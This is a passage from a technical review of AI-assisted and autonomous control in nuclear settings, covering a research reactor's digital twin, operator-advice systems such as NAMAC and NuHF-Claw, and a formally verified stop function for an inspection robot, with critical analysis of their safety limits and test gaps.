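The rod's weakness also makes remote control more practical. The power changes so little in a second that a late command hardly matters, whereas the same delay with a strong rod would be dangerous. Theos and colleagues measured an average delay of 390 milliseconds for sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals from the reactor to the twin, and they want the whole loop to finish within a second. If a reply took just as long, 220 milliseconds would be left for calculation. The laboratory has not published the delay on the much longer route through Virginia and Idaho.

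A reactor still needs protection when its control rod is weak. Without any temperature effect, a reactivity of 0.0001 left in place for an hour would raise the power almost a hundredfold. Stopping the rod's motor is not a safe fallback, because the reactivity can still be positive when the rod is motionless. Several weak rods can also have the same effect as a strong one. Ten moving together would add a reactivity of 0.001, which cuts the period to about 69 seconds by the simple formula.

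Someone also has to measure how weak the rod is. Theos and colleagues moved it in small steps and recorded how quickly the neutron count changed, while an operator compensated with the reactor's other controls. If the count rises by a fraction r each second, the period is

1/ln(1 + r) seconds.

A rise of 0.125 per cent a second gives a period of 800 seconds, which corresponds to a reactivity of about 0.0001. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from detector error, and the measurements became noticeably less certain at rod positions above 30 centimetres. The paper plots the rod's effect at each position but doesn't state its total strength, so 0.0001 is only an illustration.

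The auxiliary rod is a weak actuator, which limits what it can do. Theos and colleagues describe a full operating cycle in which the reactor went from zero to 10 per cent power, then to 65 per cent and back to zero. The reactor's strongest control rod moved only during startup and shutdown, a second changed the power level, and a third corrected small drifts. The auxiliary rod could take over only some of the third rod's work. Once the auxiliary rod reaches the end of its travel, an operator has to move one of the reactor's own rods to give it room to move again.

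### Limits inside the calculation

The twin can use several controllers to move the auxiliary rod. The simplest calculates each movement from the current error in power, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Another uses model predictive control, which forecasts the reactor's response over the next period and searches for the best sequence of rod movements. Theos and colleagues restrict that search with limits on the reactor's power, the reactivity the rod adds and how quickly power may change.

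The sequence is a short plan that an operator could at least see next to the forecast. A reinforcement-learning model normally supplies only the next movement. The paper lists reinforcement learning among the available controllers but reports no results for it. It describes the three limits as part of model predictive control and doesn't specify whether they also apply to the learned model. A separate limiter between the controller and the motor could apply the same limits whichever controller is used.

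Limits inside the calculation also depend on the twin being accurate. Its power predictions differed from the measurements by an average of 9.2 per cent over two operating cycles. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to possible errors in the measured strength of the control rods and to errors passed from one model to the next. If the auxiliary rod is twice as strong as the twin assumes, the software will allow twice the intended reactivity. This is a good reason to keep the rod's entire range harmless, since the error would then be tolerable.

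Purdue University has also publicised a learned algorithm that predicts, with 99 per cent accuracy, one indicator of how steadily the reactor is producing power. That figure applies only to this indicator, so it doesn't contradict or offset the 9.2 per cent error.

### Purdue's semi-autonomous design

Purdue has a second project whose choices are easier to inspect. In 2023, Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, set out to demonstrate "autonomous control" of PUR-1 (Chatzidakis, 2023). In later presentations, he calls it "semi-autonomous".

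Chatzidakis (2026) describes the design in slides from March. Software first identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and looks for suspicious readings. Fixed rules then narrow the list of possible control actions. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, forecasts the result of each remaining action. The software removes any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint, scores the rest with fuzzy logic and picks the highest-scoring one.

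Fuzzy logic gives a statement such as "the power is close to the target" a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so the software can weigh several loosely defined aims. The slides don't list the rules, the constraints or the scoring formula, but an invented example shows how the parts work together. The reactor is at 50 per cent power, the operator wants 51 per cent, and the power must stay below 52 per cent.

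| Rod movement | Allowed by the rules | Forecast power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 50.0% | 0.1 |
| Up 1 cm | Yes | 50.6% | 0.6 |
| Up 2 cm | Yes | 51.1% | 0.8 |
| Up 3 cm | Yes | 52.2% | Removed |
| Up 6 cm | No | No forecast | Removed |

The software raises the rod by 2 centimetres. Removing unsafe actions before choosing by score is sensible, because otherwise an action that reached the target quickly might score well enough to be chosen despite breaking a limit. The table also shows why the software did not choose 3 centimetres, which a reinforcement-learning model's output would not. At one decision a second there would be 3,600 such tables an hour, so they would be more useful to an investigator afterwards than to an operator at the time.

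The fixed rules are the only part of this selection that works without a forecast. If every forecast in the example were one percentage point too low, the chosen movement would take the power to 52.1 per cent and break the limit. An error as large as the twin's 9.2 per cent average would be 4.6 points at this power. The transformer may well do better over a few seconds, but the slides don't give its error. They also don't mention a margin for uncertainty like the one Luo and colleagues added to each forecast in their cooling plants.

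### How far the tests have gone

The published tests cover parts of the semi-autonomous design better than the whole. Chatzidakis (2024) describes programs trained on real PUR-1 data to recognise seven reactor conditions, including startup, four steady power levels and emergency shutdowns. Several standard methods did about equally well, and one made a small number of mistakes. The data cover 3,636 seconds, about an hour, and the team kept a fifth of them for testing. If the team chose those seconds at random, many would have been right next to seconds in the training set, which would make the test much easier than recognising a startup on another day.

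In March 2025 the complete loop still needed validation. Chatzidakis (2025) planned to have it control a physics-based model of the reactor, and wanted it to run at least once a second. The 2026 slides describe the architecture as complete and include tests in which the power follows a changing target. They don't give a success rate or an average error, or make clear whether the tests ran on the reactor or in simulation, so for now the design is best regarded as unproven on real equipment.

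Another part of the same project provides more detail, though only from simulation. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes work at the University of New Mexico on a digital model of VSLLIM, a proposed sodium-cooled microreactor. The team first trained neural networks on examples to predict the correct control rod positions. The predictions were highly accurate, but the networks controlled the simulated reactor so poorly in real time that the team dropped them.

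A probable reason is that small errors build up once a controller operates the equipment itself, a problem that the operators' review at the distillation column could have missed. A network that moves the rods may soon reach conditions that were missing from its training examples.

The team then trained the controller with reinforcement learning while it operated the simulated reactor. The controller completed the startup and set the rods to within 0.7 per cent of their target positions. Student researchers at Purdue also started up the simulated reactor remotely. Much of the evaluation compares the learned controller with a conventional one performing the same startup. A close match shows that the learned controller can imitate a good startup, but not that it can improve on one.

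### When the readings are false

A controller that works perfectly can still produce the wrong power if its measurements are wrong. If a sensor reads 2 per cent too low and the target is 50 per cent, the controller will raise the true power to just over 51 per cent while the display shows 50. A reading that sticks at 49 per cent is worse, because it stays below the target whatever the controller does. The controller keeps moving the rod until there is no travel left, and the true power goes on rising. If the rod has only a weak effect on power, the operators and the protection system have minutes to detect the problem.

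The twin checks for false readings by predicting each measurement and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. It squares the difference and divides by the variance expected from ordinary noise. In an example from Theos and colleagues, noise alone would push the result above a threshold of 3.84 once in twenty readings. At one reading a second, that would cause three false alarms a minute, so the software can add a margin to the threshold and count alarms over time before treating them as a fault.

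This method catches sudden changes well. A jump of three standard deviations scores about 9 and sets off the alarm immediately. A slow drift is harder to catch because the software corrects its estimate with every reading. If a false signal changes gradually enough, the estimate follows it and the difference between them stays small. Chatzidakis tested a "low level bias injection" of this general kind but doesn't state in the slides how small a bias the software could detect. According to the slides, a shortage of abnormal data can limit the learned detectors.

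Ordinary faults are likely to be more common than attacks. The ultrasonic sensor measuring the auxiliary rod's position was noisy and sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects. Theos and colleagues moved the sensor and averaged its readings over time. Averaging reduces noise but adds delay. The average of the last five readings, for example, lags a steadily moving rod by about two readings.

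During a communication failure, the twin can replace the measured power with its own prediction so that the controller keeps running. This is reasonable for a few seconds, but after that the controller increasingly relies on predictions that no measurements are correcting. A cautious design would limit how long this may last and then hand control to the operators.

The diode prevents false data on the twin's side from travelling back to the reactor's protection system, but it can't help if the protection system and the twin rely on the same faulty detector.

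### From 12 kilowatts to a power station

A Purdue engineer told Business Insider in 2019 that "there are no scenarios which would put the Purdue facility in an unsafe state". If that is right, PUR-1 is an excellent place to try a learned controller, but a trial without incident there is very weak evidence that the controller is safe, because even a terrible one could not have made the reactor unsafe. The demonstration does support the arrangement around the controller, by showing that readings can leave a working reactor, software far away can respond in time, and its commands can reach a rod without passing through the reactor's control system.

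That arrangement would be much harder to use in a power reactor, because a weak rod could not make the large changes in output that an electricity grid may require. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) models a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, as it follows demand. The controller adjusts both groups of control rods and the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, dissolved in the cooling water. The temperature of the water entering the core also changes with turbine power, and all these quantities affect one another. A learned controller that could adjust the main rods and the boron would no longer be harmless by design, so its safety would depend much more on a limiter that accounts for how the reactor behaves.

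Dave and Lee (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, propose a two-layer control system for a 320-megawatt reactor. The upper layer accepts or rejects each request to change the power according to a set of constraints, and controllers in the lower layer carry out the accepted requests. The upper layer could also check requests from a learned planner, which would ask for a new power level but never move the control rods directly. But the upper layer has to predict what the reactor will do, and part of its model comes from data, so it has the same weakness as the twin's limits.

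Shutting down also gives less protection in a large reactor. Fission products continue to give off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the previous power. In PUR-1 that is less than a kilowatt, which the pool can easily absorb, but in a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat it is about 200 megawatts, and the plant has to keep removing heat for days. A controller that also ran the pumps or valves needed for cooling could therefore cause serious damage even after every control rod had gone in correctly.

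## Advice for reactor operators from planning software

Software that only gives advice is less dangerous than a learned controller that moves a power reactor's rods or pumps, because operators still take every action. But they have to judge the advice, sometimes within a minute of a fault. In 2026, US plants use AI assistants mostly for paperwork. Software that recommends control actions is still at the research stage, and the published tests of NAMAC, NuHF-Claw and a language model that proposes rod movements all used simulators.

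### What plants use in 2026

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all 94 US reactors have been offered AI this year and most have accepted. The AI assistants have a modest role. A plant has to document how it responds to every problem, from cracked pavement to a reactor fault, and the assistants help staff search these records and file reports faster.

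The first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant did similar work. Pacific Gas & Electric chose it to process documents at Diablo Canyon in California, according to Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024). Some companies build their own tools. Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) describes how Southern Nuclear employees made AI agents for jobs such as reviewing plant performance figures.

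The most widely available assistant is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Atomic Canyon (2026) released it to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competition, and that Constellation Energy, which owns the largest US nuclear fleet, already uses NIVA.

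NIVA has two parts. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions. The other searches accounts of past events at nuclear plants by meaning instead of keyword. Answers cite the source records, so an engineer can check them. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting guide, with a pilot planned for late 2026.

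An assistant can affect a plant without any connection to its controls. IEEE Spectrum stresses that NIVA and the language models sold by Nuclearn, another supplier, report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", which is true in the sense that they don't send commands. But in July Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor data with maintenance records and operators' logs to help staff diagnose alarms, and says several plants already use it. If it misdiagnosed a real alarm as a nuisance alarm, staff might leave a failing pump running.

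Nuclearn claims significantly better response times but gives no figures, which seems to be common. ScottMadden, a consultancy, has counted more than 60 AI deployments across the US fleet. About 60 per cent of them are in active use with no quantified operating benefit.

In July, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a much more ambitious proposal called ADANES. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as a five-layer AI system for controlling reactors from design to decommissioning. But the name stands for "Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System", so it is unclear how much of the proposal is AI and how much is a new kind of reactor.

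### A pump loses half its speed

NAMAC (Nearly Autonomous Management and Control) is an older research system that recommends what to do about a fault. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994. Two pumps push liquid sodium through the core to carry heat away. In the test, one pump slows to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, and the fuel heats up. The hottest point at the centre of the fuel must stay below 685 °C.

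Lin and colleagues assume that no sensor can measure that temperature directly. A neural network therefore estimates it from the sodium temperature at one place above the core and two below. NAMAC then lists possible responses, each of which combines a new speed for the healthy pump with a fuel temperature at which the pump should start to accelerate. A second network forecasts the highest fuel temperature for each response. NAMAC ranks the responses by

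safety margin = 685 °C − highest forecast temperature,

and recommends the one with the largest margin. The training data came from 1,024 simulated runs, which covered 32 pump speeds and 32 starting temperatures.

Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended running the healthy pump at 150 per cent of its normal speed, immediately.

| | Highest fuel temperature | Compared with the limit |
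|---|---|---|
| No action | 698.8 °C | 13.8 °C above |
| Recommended action, as forecast | 664.1 °C | 20.9 °C below |
| Recommended action, as simulated | 655.5 °C | 29.5 °C below |

The advice was good, and the forecast erred by 8.6 °C in the cautious direction. The estimate of the current fuel temperature was less accurate, with an error of up to 13 °C during those first ten seconds. That error is almost as large as the difference between the limit and the temperature the fuel would reach if the operator did nothing. Lin and colleagues had set an acceptable error of 5 per cent, or about 30 °C, which is larger than the forecast margin. An estimate could therefore meet their standard and still be wrong about whether the fuel was over the limit.

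NAMAC can also plot the safety margin of every response it evaluated. An operator who asks "why not 120 per cent?" could use the plot to see whether a gentler response also keeps the fuel below 685 °C. NAMAC ranks responses by temperature alone, without accounting for wear, so the ranking favours running the one healthy pump as hard as allowed. Lin and colleagues left pump reliability to later work. Until it is included, an operator worried about losing the second pump has a good reason to choose a response that NAMAC ranks lower.

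Operators would have little time to consider the recommendation. Without any action, the fuel reached its peak temperature 53.5 seconds after the fault, or 43.5 seconds after the recommendation, and it crossed the limit earlier. The test did not show whether operators could respond in time, because none took part and the software sent its recommendations straight to the simulator. The simulation also paused while NAMAC did its calculations.

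### Faults that NAMAC had not seen

The test was also easy in other respects. The sensors were perfect, NAMAC had immediate notice of the accident, and the same program generated the training data and simulated the reactor. Lin and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the neural networks' errors. The result is therefore evidence that the networks learned the simulation well, but not that the simulation matches a real reactor.

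Lin and colleagues then varied how fast the pump slowed. When it slowed at the same rate as in training, NAMAC correctly predicted whether each outcome would be safe, even with different final speeds. When the pump slowed more gently, NAMAC was usually right and sometimes too cautious. But when the pump slowed faster than in training, NAMAC often forecast a safe outcome in cases where the fuel exceeded the limit. This is the worst kind of error for an adviser, and it occurred in the most severe accidents.

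NAMAC has a safeguard for such cases, a discrepancy checker, which compares the fuel temperature with the forecast once the recommended action is under way. If the gap is too large, the checker alerts the operator and recommends the fallback, a scram (the rapid insertion of the control rods). Lin and colleagues write that the checker would catch the unsafe cases, but they left it out of those tests.

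The checker cannot measure the fuel temperature, so, like the rest of NAMAC, it relies on the neural network that made the original diagnosis. Suppose this network always reads 15 °C too low and the fuel is heading for 690 °C, which is 5 °C over the limit. The forecast starts from the low estimate and might predict a peak of 675 °C. When the fuel reaches 690 °C, the network reports 675 °C, so the checker finds no discrepancy. The checker is better at catching a forecast that goes wrong after a correct diagnosis. Checking against a measurement that the diagnosis doesn't use, such as the sodium flow, would make the checker more independent.

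### A hundred thousand simulated manoeuvres

NAMAC chooses from a grid of responses that engineers defined. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* instead uses a language model that writes its own control-rod movements. The model has 360 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Given a target power, it proposes how to move the rods, and a reactor simulator called KOMODO runs the proposal. The proposal succeeds if the final power is close enough to the target.

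This is a better test than comparing the proposal with a stored answer, because different rod movements can lead to the same power. A model that finds another valid solution should not lose marks for it.

The researchers trained the model on 1,000 simulated scenarios and then on larger sets of up to 100,000. With the largest set, the share of runs that ended within 1 per cent of the target rose from 6.0 to 92.0 per cent, and runs that ended more than 10 per cent from the target disappeared. The variance of the results fell by a factor of about 500, so their standard deviation fell by a factor of about 22.

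These are large improvements, but with 2,000 test runs for each training set, a success rate of 92 per cent means that about 160 runs missed the 1 per cent target. Large errors are also still possible, because 2,000 independent runs without one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 per cent, or one run in 670. The result is fairly strong evidence that large errors are rare in scenarios like those tested, but it covers only the final power and not the peak before it.

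The results don't show that the model is reliable outside those scenarios. The paper says it covers a single-step task under normal simulated conditions and does not yet address abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the model's uncertainty about its own answers. Another 100,000 scenarios of the same kind would not help with a jammed rod if none of them included one. The model also succeeded in more than 94 per cent of runs on a second, simpler simulator, but the researchers had adapted it to that simulator first. This suggests that the training method works for more than one simulator, but it doesn't test how the model performs in unexpected conditions.

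Reactors move their rods in groups called banks, and the model's reliance on one bank makes a jammed rod a practical concern. The model moved only one bank in about 95 per cent of runs, and it used the same bank in 76 per cent, although only 30 per cent of its training examples used that bank alone. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has found the most dependable strategy, which may be right in normal operation. If that bank jammed, however, the model would have to switch to another strategy, and nobody has shown that it would.

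A control room could also use the simulator to screen proposals. The paper suggests that operators could generate and check dozens of candidate strategies in real time. Software could then discard any that missed the target in simulation and show the operator only the rest. If each proposal had an independent 8 per cent chance of missing, three in a row would all miss only about once in 2,000 attempts. In practice, if the first proposal misses, the next two are probably more likely to miss as well, because they are for the same reactor state. The software would also let a bad proposal through if the simulator had the same error as the model. The paper therefore presents the model as one component among other safeguards, and does not claim that it is safe by itself.

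### From a written procedure to mouse clicks

Operators spend much of their time following written procedures. In a digital control room, they must find the right menu, screen and button for each step. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that maps each step to the necessary clicks, estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake, and requires human approval when the risk is too high.

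Xiao and colleagues use the example of shutting down a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor on a full-scale simulator at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The procedure begins by reducing power to about 50 per cent. NuHF-Claw turns this into four actions: open the procedure menu, choose "Coordination Control", click the thermal power setting and type 50. The operator then alternates between reducing the flow of feedwater and inserting control rods, to keep the steam at the right temperature, and checks 12 valves before the shutdown loop can start. One of the longer paths through the screens takes 11 consecutive interactions, and the researchers warn that operators could lose track of what they are doing there.

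A list of clicks is exact, but people cannot easily check it. For the step "decrease feedwater flow", the published sequence clicks the screen position 1661 across and 631 down, then types 49. The paper's table labels that position "Steam Temperature" and puts feedwater flow somewhere else. The explanation may be harmless, such as a wrong label in the table, but an operator who approved the words "decrease feedwater flow" could not see the mismatch. A safer display would show the control's name, present value and proposed value just before the click, much like the channel list that Osprey can show accelerator operators.

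### Putting a number on workload

NuHF-Claw simulates the operator with ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and action. The simulation produces a workload score for each operator and an estimate of how long the procedure will take.

Several people run the control room, which manages two reactors. The simulation gave the busiest operator a workload score of 55.83, against 33.33 and 36.67 for two colleagues. The scores combine six ratings from 0 to 100, in the style of a standard NASA questionnaire. For the busiest operator, the ratings were 100 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 100 for time pressure, 95 for performance, 100 for effort and 20 for frustration. The published scores match a simple average in which good performance counts as low workload, so 95 becomes 5:

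(100 + 10 + 100 + 5 + 100 + 20)/6 = 55.83.

This operator is at the maximum for mental demand, time pressure and effort, but the average score looks moderate because sitting and clicking a mouse is not physically demanding. A gate that intervened only at a score of 60 would treat this operator as having spare capacity.

The time estimate feeds into the probability of failure. Xiao and colleagues follow US regulatory guidance and assume that the time required has a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail of slow responses, with a shape parameter of 0.28. The chance of running out of time is then

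1 − Φ(ln(time available/median time required)/0.28),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the operator has 15 minutes and the simulation predicts a median of 10. The chance of running out of time is about 7 per cent. If the true median is 12 minutes, the chance is about 21 per cent. An error of two minutes in the simulated operator's speed has nearly tripled the risk, which could easily change whether it exceeds a threshold.

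A language model separately uses a database of human reliability research to estimate the chance of a mental error, such as misreading the situation. NuHF-Claw combines both estimates and compares the result with a threshold. If the risk is low, the software may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the software can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and nothing happens until the operator approves the suggestion.

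### How Xiao and colleagues tested it

No licensed operators took part. Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students in nuclear science, trained them on the simulator and offered them an incentive to work quickly. Elsewhere the paper mentions six participants, and at one point it calls them "operators". A total of three participants also doesn't fit the amount of data reported. Each participant spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task, so three people would have produced at most two hours of data, but the paper reports about three hours.

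The workload estimates have some support. Xiao and colleagues report that the estimates agreed with questionnaires the participants filled in afterwards, and that the model explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. They don't publish the questionnaire scores or say how many observations the percentage is based on. They also report that the predicted times closely matched recordings of the participants' mouse movements, but don't give the figures.

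The error probabilities have much less support. The paper gives no error probability for the shutdown scenario and no count of participants' mistakes. Participants also circled each step on a card before doing it and crossed it off afterwards, which eliminated skipped steps. This is good practice in a control room, but it removed one kind of error that such a model should predict. Even with a full count of mistakes, a few sessions could not test a small probability.

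The approval threshold has even less support. Xiao and colleagues don't state its value or explain how they chose it, and they report no trial in which the gate blocked an action or an operator refused a suggestion. They plan longer tests with working control-room crews.

Those crews might expose a problem with the basic idea. The gate requires approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when that operator is least able to check a suggestion carefully. Approving it also adds a task for someone who already has too many. A separate risk is that people trust the software too readily. In the shutdown example, it would make more sense to send the suggestion to the colleague whose workload score was 33.33.

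The estimate may also arrive too late. The language model can take up to 150 seconds to assess the risk of a mental error, but the fuel in NAMAC's pump accident reached its peak in 53.5 seconds. Xiao and colleagues intend to make the software faster. A simpler solution would be to require approval for every command that changes the plant, and let the software help operators find the right screen without approval. This rule doesn't require estimating anyone's state of mind, and engineers could test it by trying to send a command without approval.

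## A nuclear inspection robot with a separately verified stop function

When a safety rule is simple enough, engineers can prove that a program follows it instead of relying on tests alone. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes an attempt to do this for a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material. An ordinary, unverified navigation system drives the robot, and a separate program with a single rule stops it when an obstacle is too close. The University of Manchester researchers tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, but not at a nuclear site.

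### An unverified driver and a separate stop

The robot is a Scout Mini, a 20-kilogram four-wheel-drive research vehicle from AgileX Robotics. Its software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools that lets separate programs exchange messages. A laser scanner measures the distance to objects around the robot. The navigation software compares these distances with a stored map to estimate the robot's position, plans a path to the next inspection point and sends velocity commands to the wheels. A noisy reading or a wrong position estimate can therefore lead to an unsafe movement.

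The stop is a *safety instrumented function*, which Taylor and Benjumea's *Nuclear Inspection Case Study* defines as one that achieves and maintains a safe state in hazardous conditions. It is a small program that runs outside ROS and watches for obstacles. It sends its stop signal to a second program, the interceptor, which receives every velocity command before it reaches the wheels. The interceptor normally forwards commands unchanged, but after a stop signal it sends zero velocity instead.

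As built, the stop function is a limiter because it replaces commands and shares a computer with the navigation software. Benjumea and colleagues want the final version to have its own computer and sensors, which would make it a protection system.

### From a hazard to a formula

The work began with a hazard analysis of a hypothetical routine inspection. The hazards include a collision that spreads radioactive material, a flat battery that strands the robot, and contamination of the staff who have to retrieve it. The team derived about 40 requirements and assigned all but four to the navigation side. The other four require the safety system to make an emergency stop near an obstacle, return to the start if an obstacle comes within a set range, return if the battery is critically low, and leave if radiation exceeds its limit.

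For the prototype, Benjumea and colleagues chose the emergency stop. If the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must "stop immediately". They entered this in FRET, a tool that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, the component and the response:

whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped

FRET translated the sentence into temporal logic:

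G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if ... then", and F means "now or at some later moment". The whole formula means that whenever the robot is too close to something, it stops at that moment or later.

The formula drops the word "immediately" because the verification software the team used cannot handle explicit times. A program that stopped the robot ten minutes after it hit a wall would therefore satisfy the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and leave checking real-time behaviour to future work.

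### One rule, checked along every path

The team wrote the safety function in Gwendolen, a language for programs that keep a list of facts and apply rules when the list changes. This program has one rule, which sends the stop signal and adds "stopped" to the list when "too close" appears there. "Too close" is a *percept*, a fact that comes from the sensors. Separate Java code finds the smallest distance in each laser scan and adds the percept if that distance is below 0.05 metres.

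*Model checking* explores every path a program could take, rather than the single path an ordinary test runs, and looks for one that violates the formula. The number of paths can grow very quickly, so a tiny program is much easier to check. The model checker, AJPF, ran the real Gwendolen program but replaced the laser data with randomly generated facts. It confirmed that whenever the list contains "too close", it will eventually contain "stopped".

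Both facts are only entries on a list. The program adds "stopped" as soon as it has sent the signal, without checking whether the wheels have stopped. If the motors didn't respond, the robot would keep rolling and the proved statement would still be true. The Scout Mini has wheel rotation sensors, so a later version could add "stopped" only when they read zero and cut the power if they don't.

The method printed in the paper for generating random facts produces "stopped" but never "too close". Unless another part of the software supplied "too close" during the check, the result is trivial, because nothing can violate an if-then statement whose condition is never true. The code is public, so anyone can test this by deleting the program's only rule and running the check again. If the checker still finds no violation, the original result was trivial.

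### The program between the navigation and the wheels

The interceptor is written in Python. To verify it, Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each piece of code must achieve, and the verifier tries to prove that it does so for every possible input. Dafny automatically proved that the model outputs zero velocity after a stop request and otherwise outputs its input unchanged.

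But the Python program controls the wheels, and the researchers wrote the Dafny model by hand, so the proof would not reveal a mistake in the Python code that is missing from the model. The model also represents a velocity as three whole numbers, whereas a ROS velocity command has six decimal values, three for movement and three for rotation. Rotation matters because the robot is 627 mm long and 550 mm wide, and when it turns on the spot, its corners swing 14 cm beyond its sides. If an interceptor cancelled movement but not rotation, the robot could knock over a drum. There is no sign that the real interceptor does this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

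The model and the paper's description also differ on when the robot may move again. In the model, the stop lasts until a message cancels it. In the description, the robot may move once no new stop signals arrive. The second rule is more dangerous, because a safety program that has crashed also sends no stop signals.

Together, the two checks support only the claims that the safety program responds correctly if "too close" is on the list, and that the interceptor's modelled logic replaces the velocity with zero if a stop request reaches it. The proofs don't cover the processing of the laser data, the delivery of messages, the operating system, the motors or the safety of the robot as a whole. This narrow scope is reasonable, since *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that safety claims in nuclear use cover only specific parts of the system.

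### How far the robot travels before it stops

Whether 5 cm is enough depends on the robot's speed v, the delay t between the obstacle coming within range and the brakes acting, and the deceleration a. During the delay the robot travels v·t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The distance needed is

v·t + v²/(2a).

At 0.5 metres a second, the robot travels the whole 5 cm during a 0.1-second delay, so it hits the obstacle at full speed just as the brakes start to act. The table is based on the same delay and an assumed deceleration of 2 m/s².

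| Speed | Travelled during delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1.0 cm | 0.3 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 0.29 m/s | 2.9 cm | 2.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 5.0 cm | 6.3 cm | 11.3 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 cm | 56 cm | 71 cm |
| 3 m/s | 30 cm | 225 cm | 255 cm |

Benjumea and colleagues don't report the robot's speed, delay or deceleration, so it's unclear which row is closest to their tests. The manufacturer, AgileX Robotics, gives inconsistent figures for top speed. Its *SCOUT MINI Research and Development Kit and Pro* (2021) gives 10.8 km/h, or 3 metres a second, while its *SCOUT MINI* gives both 10 km/h and 1.5 metres a second. The robot would probably move much more slowly during an indoor inspection.

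The requirements do include a speed limit, but its value is still the placeholder "X", and the team assigned it to the navigation system. The stop function therefore works only if unverified software keeps the speed down. The interceptor would be a better place for the limit, because every command already passes through it and one more comparison would be easy to prove correct.

### Where the delay comes from

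The paper doesn't name the scanner, but its data include the manufacturer's name, Velodyne, and the Pro version of AgileX's kit includes a Velodyne VLP-16. The VLP-16 rotates 5 to 20 times a second. At ten rotations a second, up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the beam returns to an obstacle, so the rotation alone can take as long as the entire delay in the table, before any software has run.

Messages between programs may add much less delay. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, measured a related monitor for ROS 2, the newer version of ROS. Like the safety function, the monitor exchanges messages with a separate program over a network connection. In one setting it added 5 to 8 milliseconds to each complete action. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel at most 4 millimetres in that time. But these are typical values from a desktop computer doing one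 short task at a time. A safety function needs a guaranteed worst-case figure, which the version of ROS on the Scout Mini doesn't provide because it is not a real-time system.

### What the scanner measures

The VLP-16 is accurate to within 3 cm, so an obstacle that appears to be 5 cm away may be only 2 cm away. With the delay and deceleration in the table, this error lowers the highest safe speed from 0.29 to 0.15 metres a second.

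A more basic problem is that a laser scanner measures distance from itself, not from the robot's edge. If the scanner is above the middle of the robot, the front edge is about 31 cm ahead of it. A barrel touching the front would give a reading of 31 cm, and the rule would never apply. The Java code printed in the paper compares the reading directly with 5 cm. The robot did stop in the tests, so something must have corrected for this distance, but the paper doesn't explain what. The proof could not have caught a mistake here, because it takes the percept as given.

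A better threshold would depend on the stopping distance. At 0.5 metres a second, the stopping distance in the table is 11.3 cm, and adding 3 cm for the scanner's error gives about 15 cm. Watanabe's *safety_limiter* describes an existing ROS package that limits a vehicle's speed by predicting its motion, which is closer to the Simplex rule. However, a fixed threshold of 15 cm with an enforced speed limit would be almost as easy to verify as the present rule. The robot would then need a passage 85 cm wide instead of 65 cm, because an obstacle on either side also triggers the stop.

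### What happened in the tests

In the simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points in a model of a nuclear waste store and return to its starting position. The safety function stopped it so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot's paths further from obstacles. The safety function still stopped the robot several times after that.

In the laboratory, the researchers placed cones and barrels around the robot, moved some away from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case. Taylor and Benjumea expect that a complete map of the room will probably not be available in advance, so moving the obstacles made the test more realistic.

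Benjumea and colleagues don't report how many stops they tested or how much space was left after each one. Those distances would be the most useful addition to the proof. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives

t + v/(2a),

so measurements at several speeds should lie on a straight line. The line's value at zero speed is the delay, and its slope gives the deceleration. A tape measure and an afternoon of driving would provide a first estimate of both.

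Benjumea and colleagues take the repeated stops in simulation as evidence that the safety function works and is needed. This interpretation is fair, but each stop is also a demand on the safety function. Anderson and Dennis (2023) warn in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* that frequent demands can wear out a safety device and lead operators to ignore or disable it.

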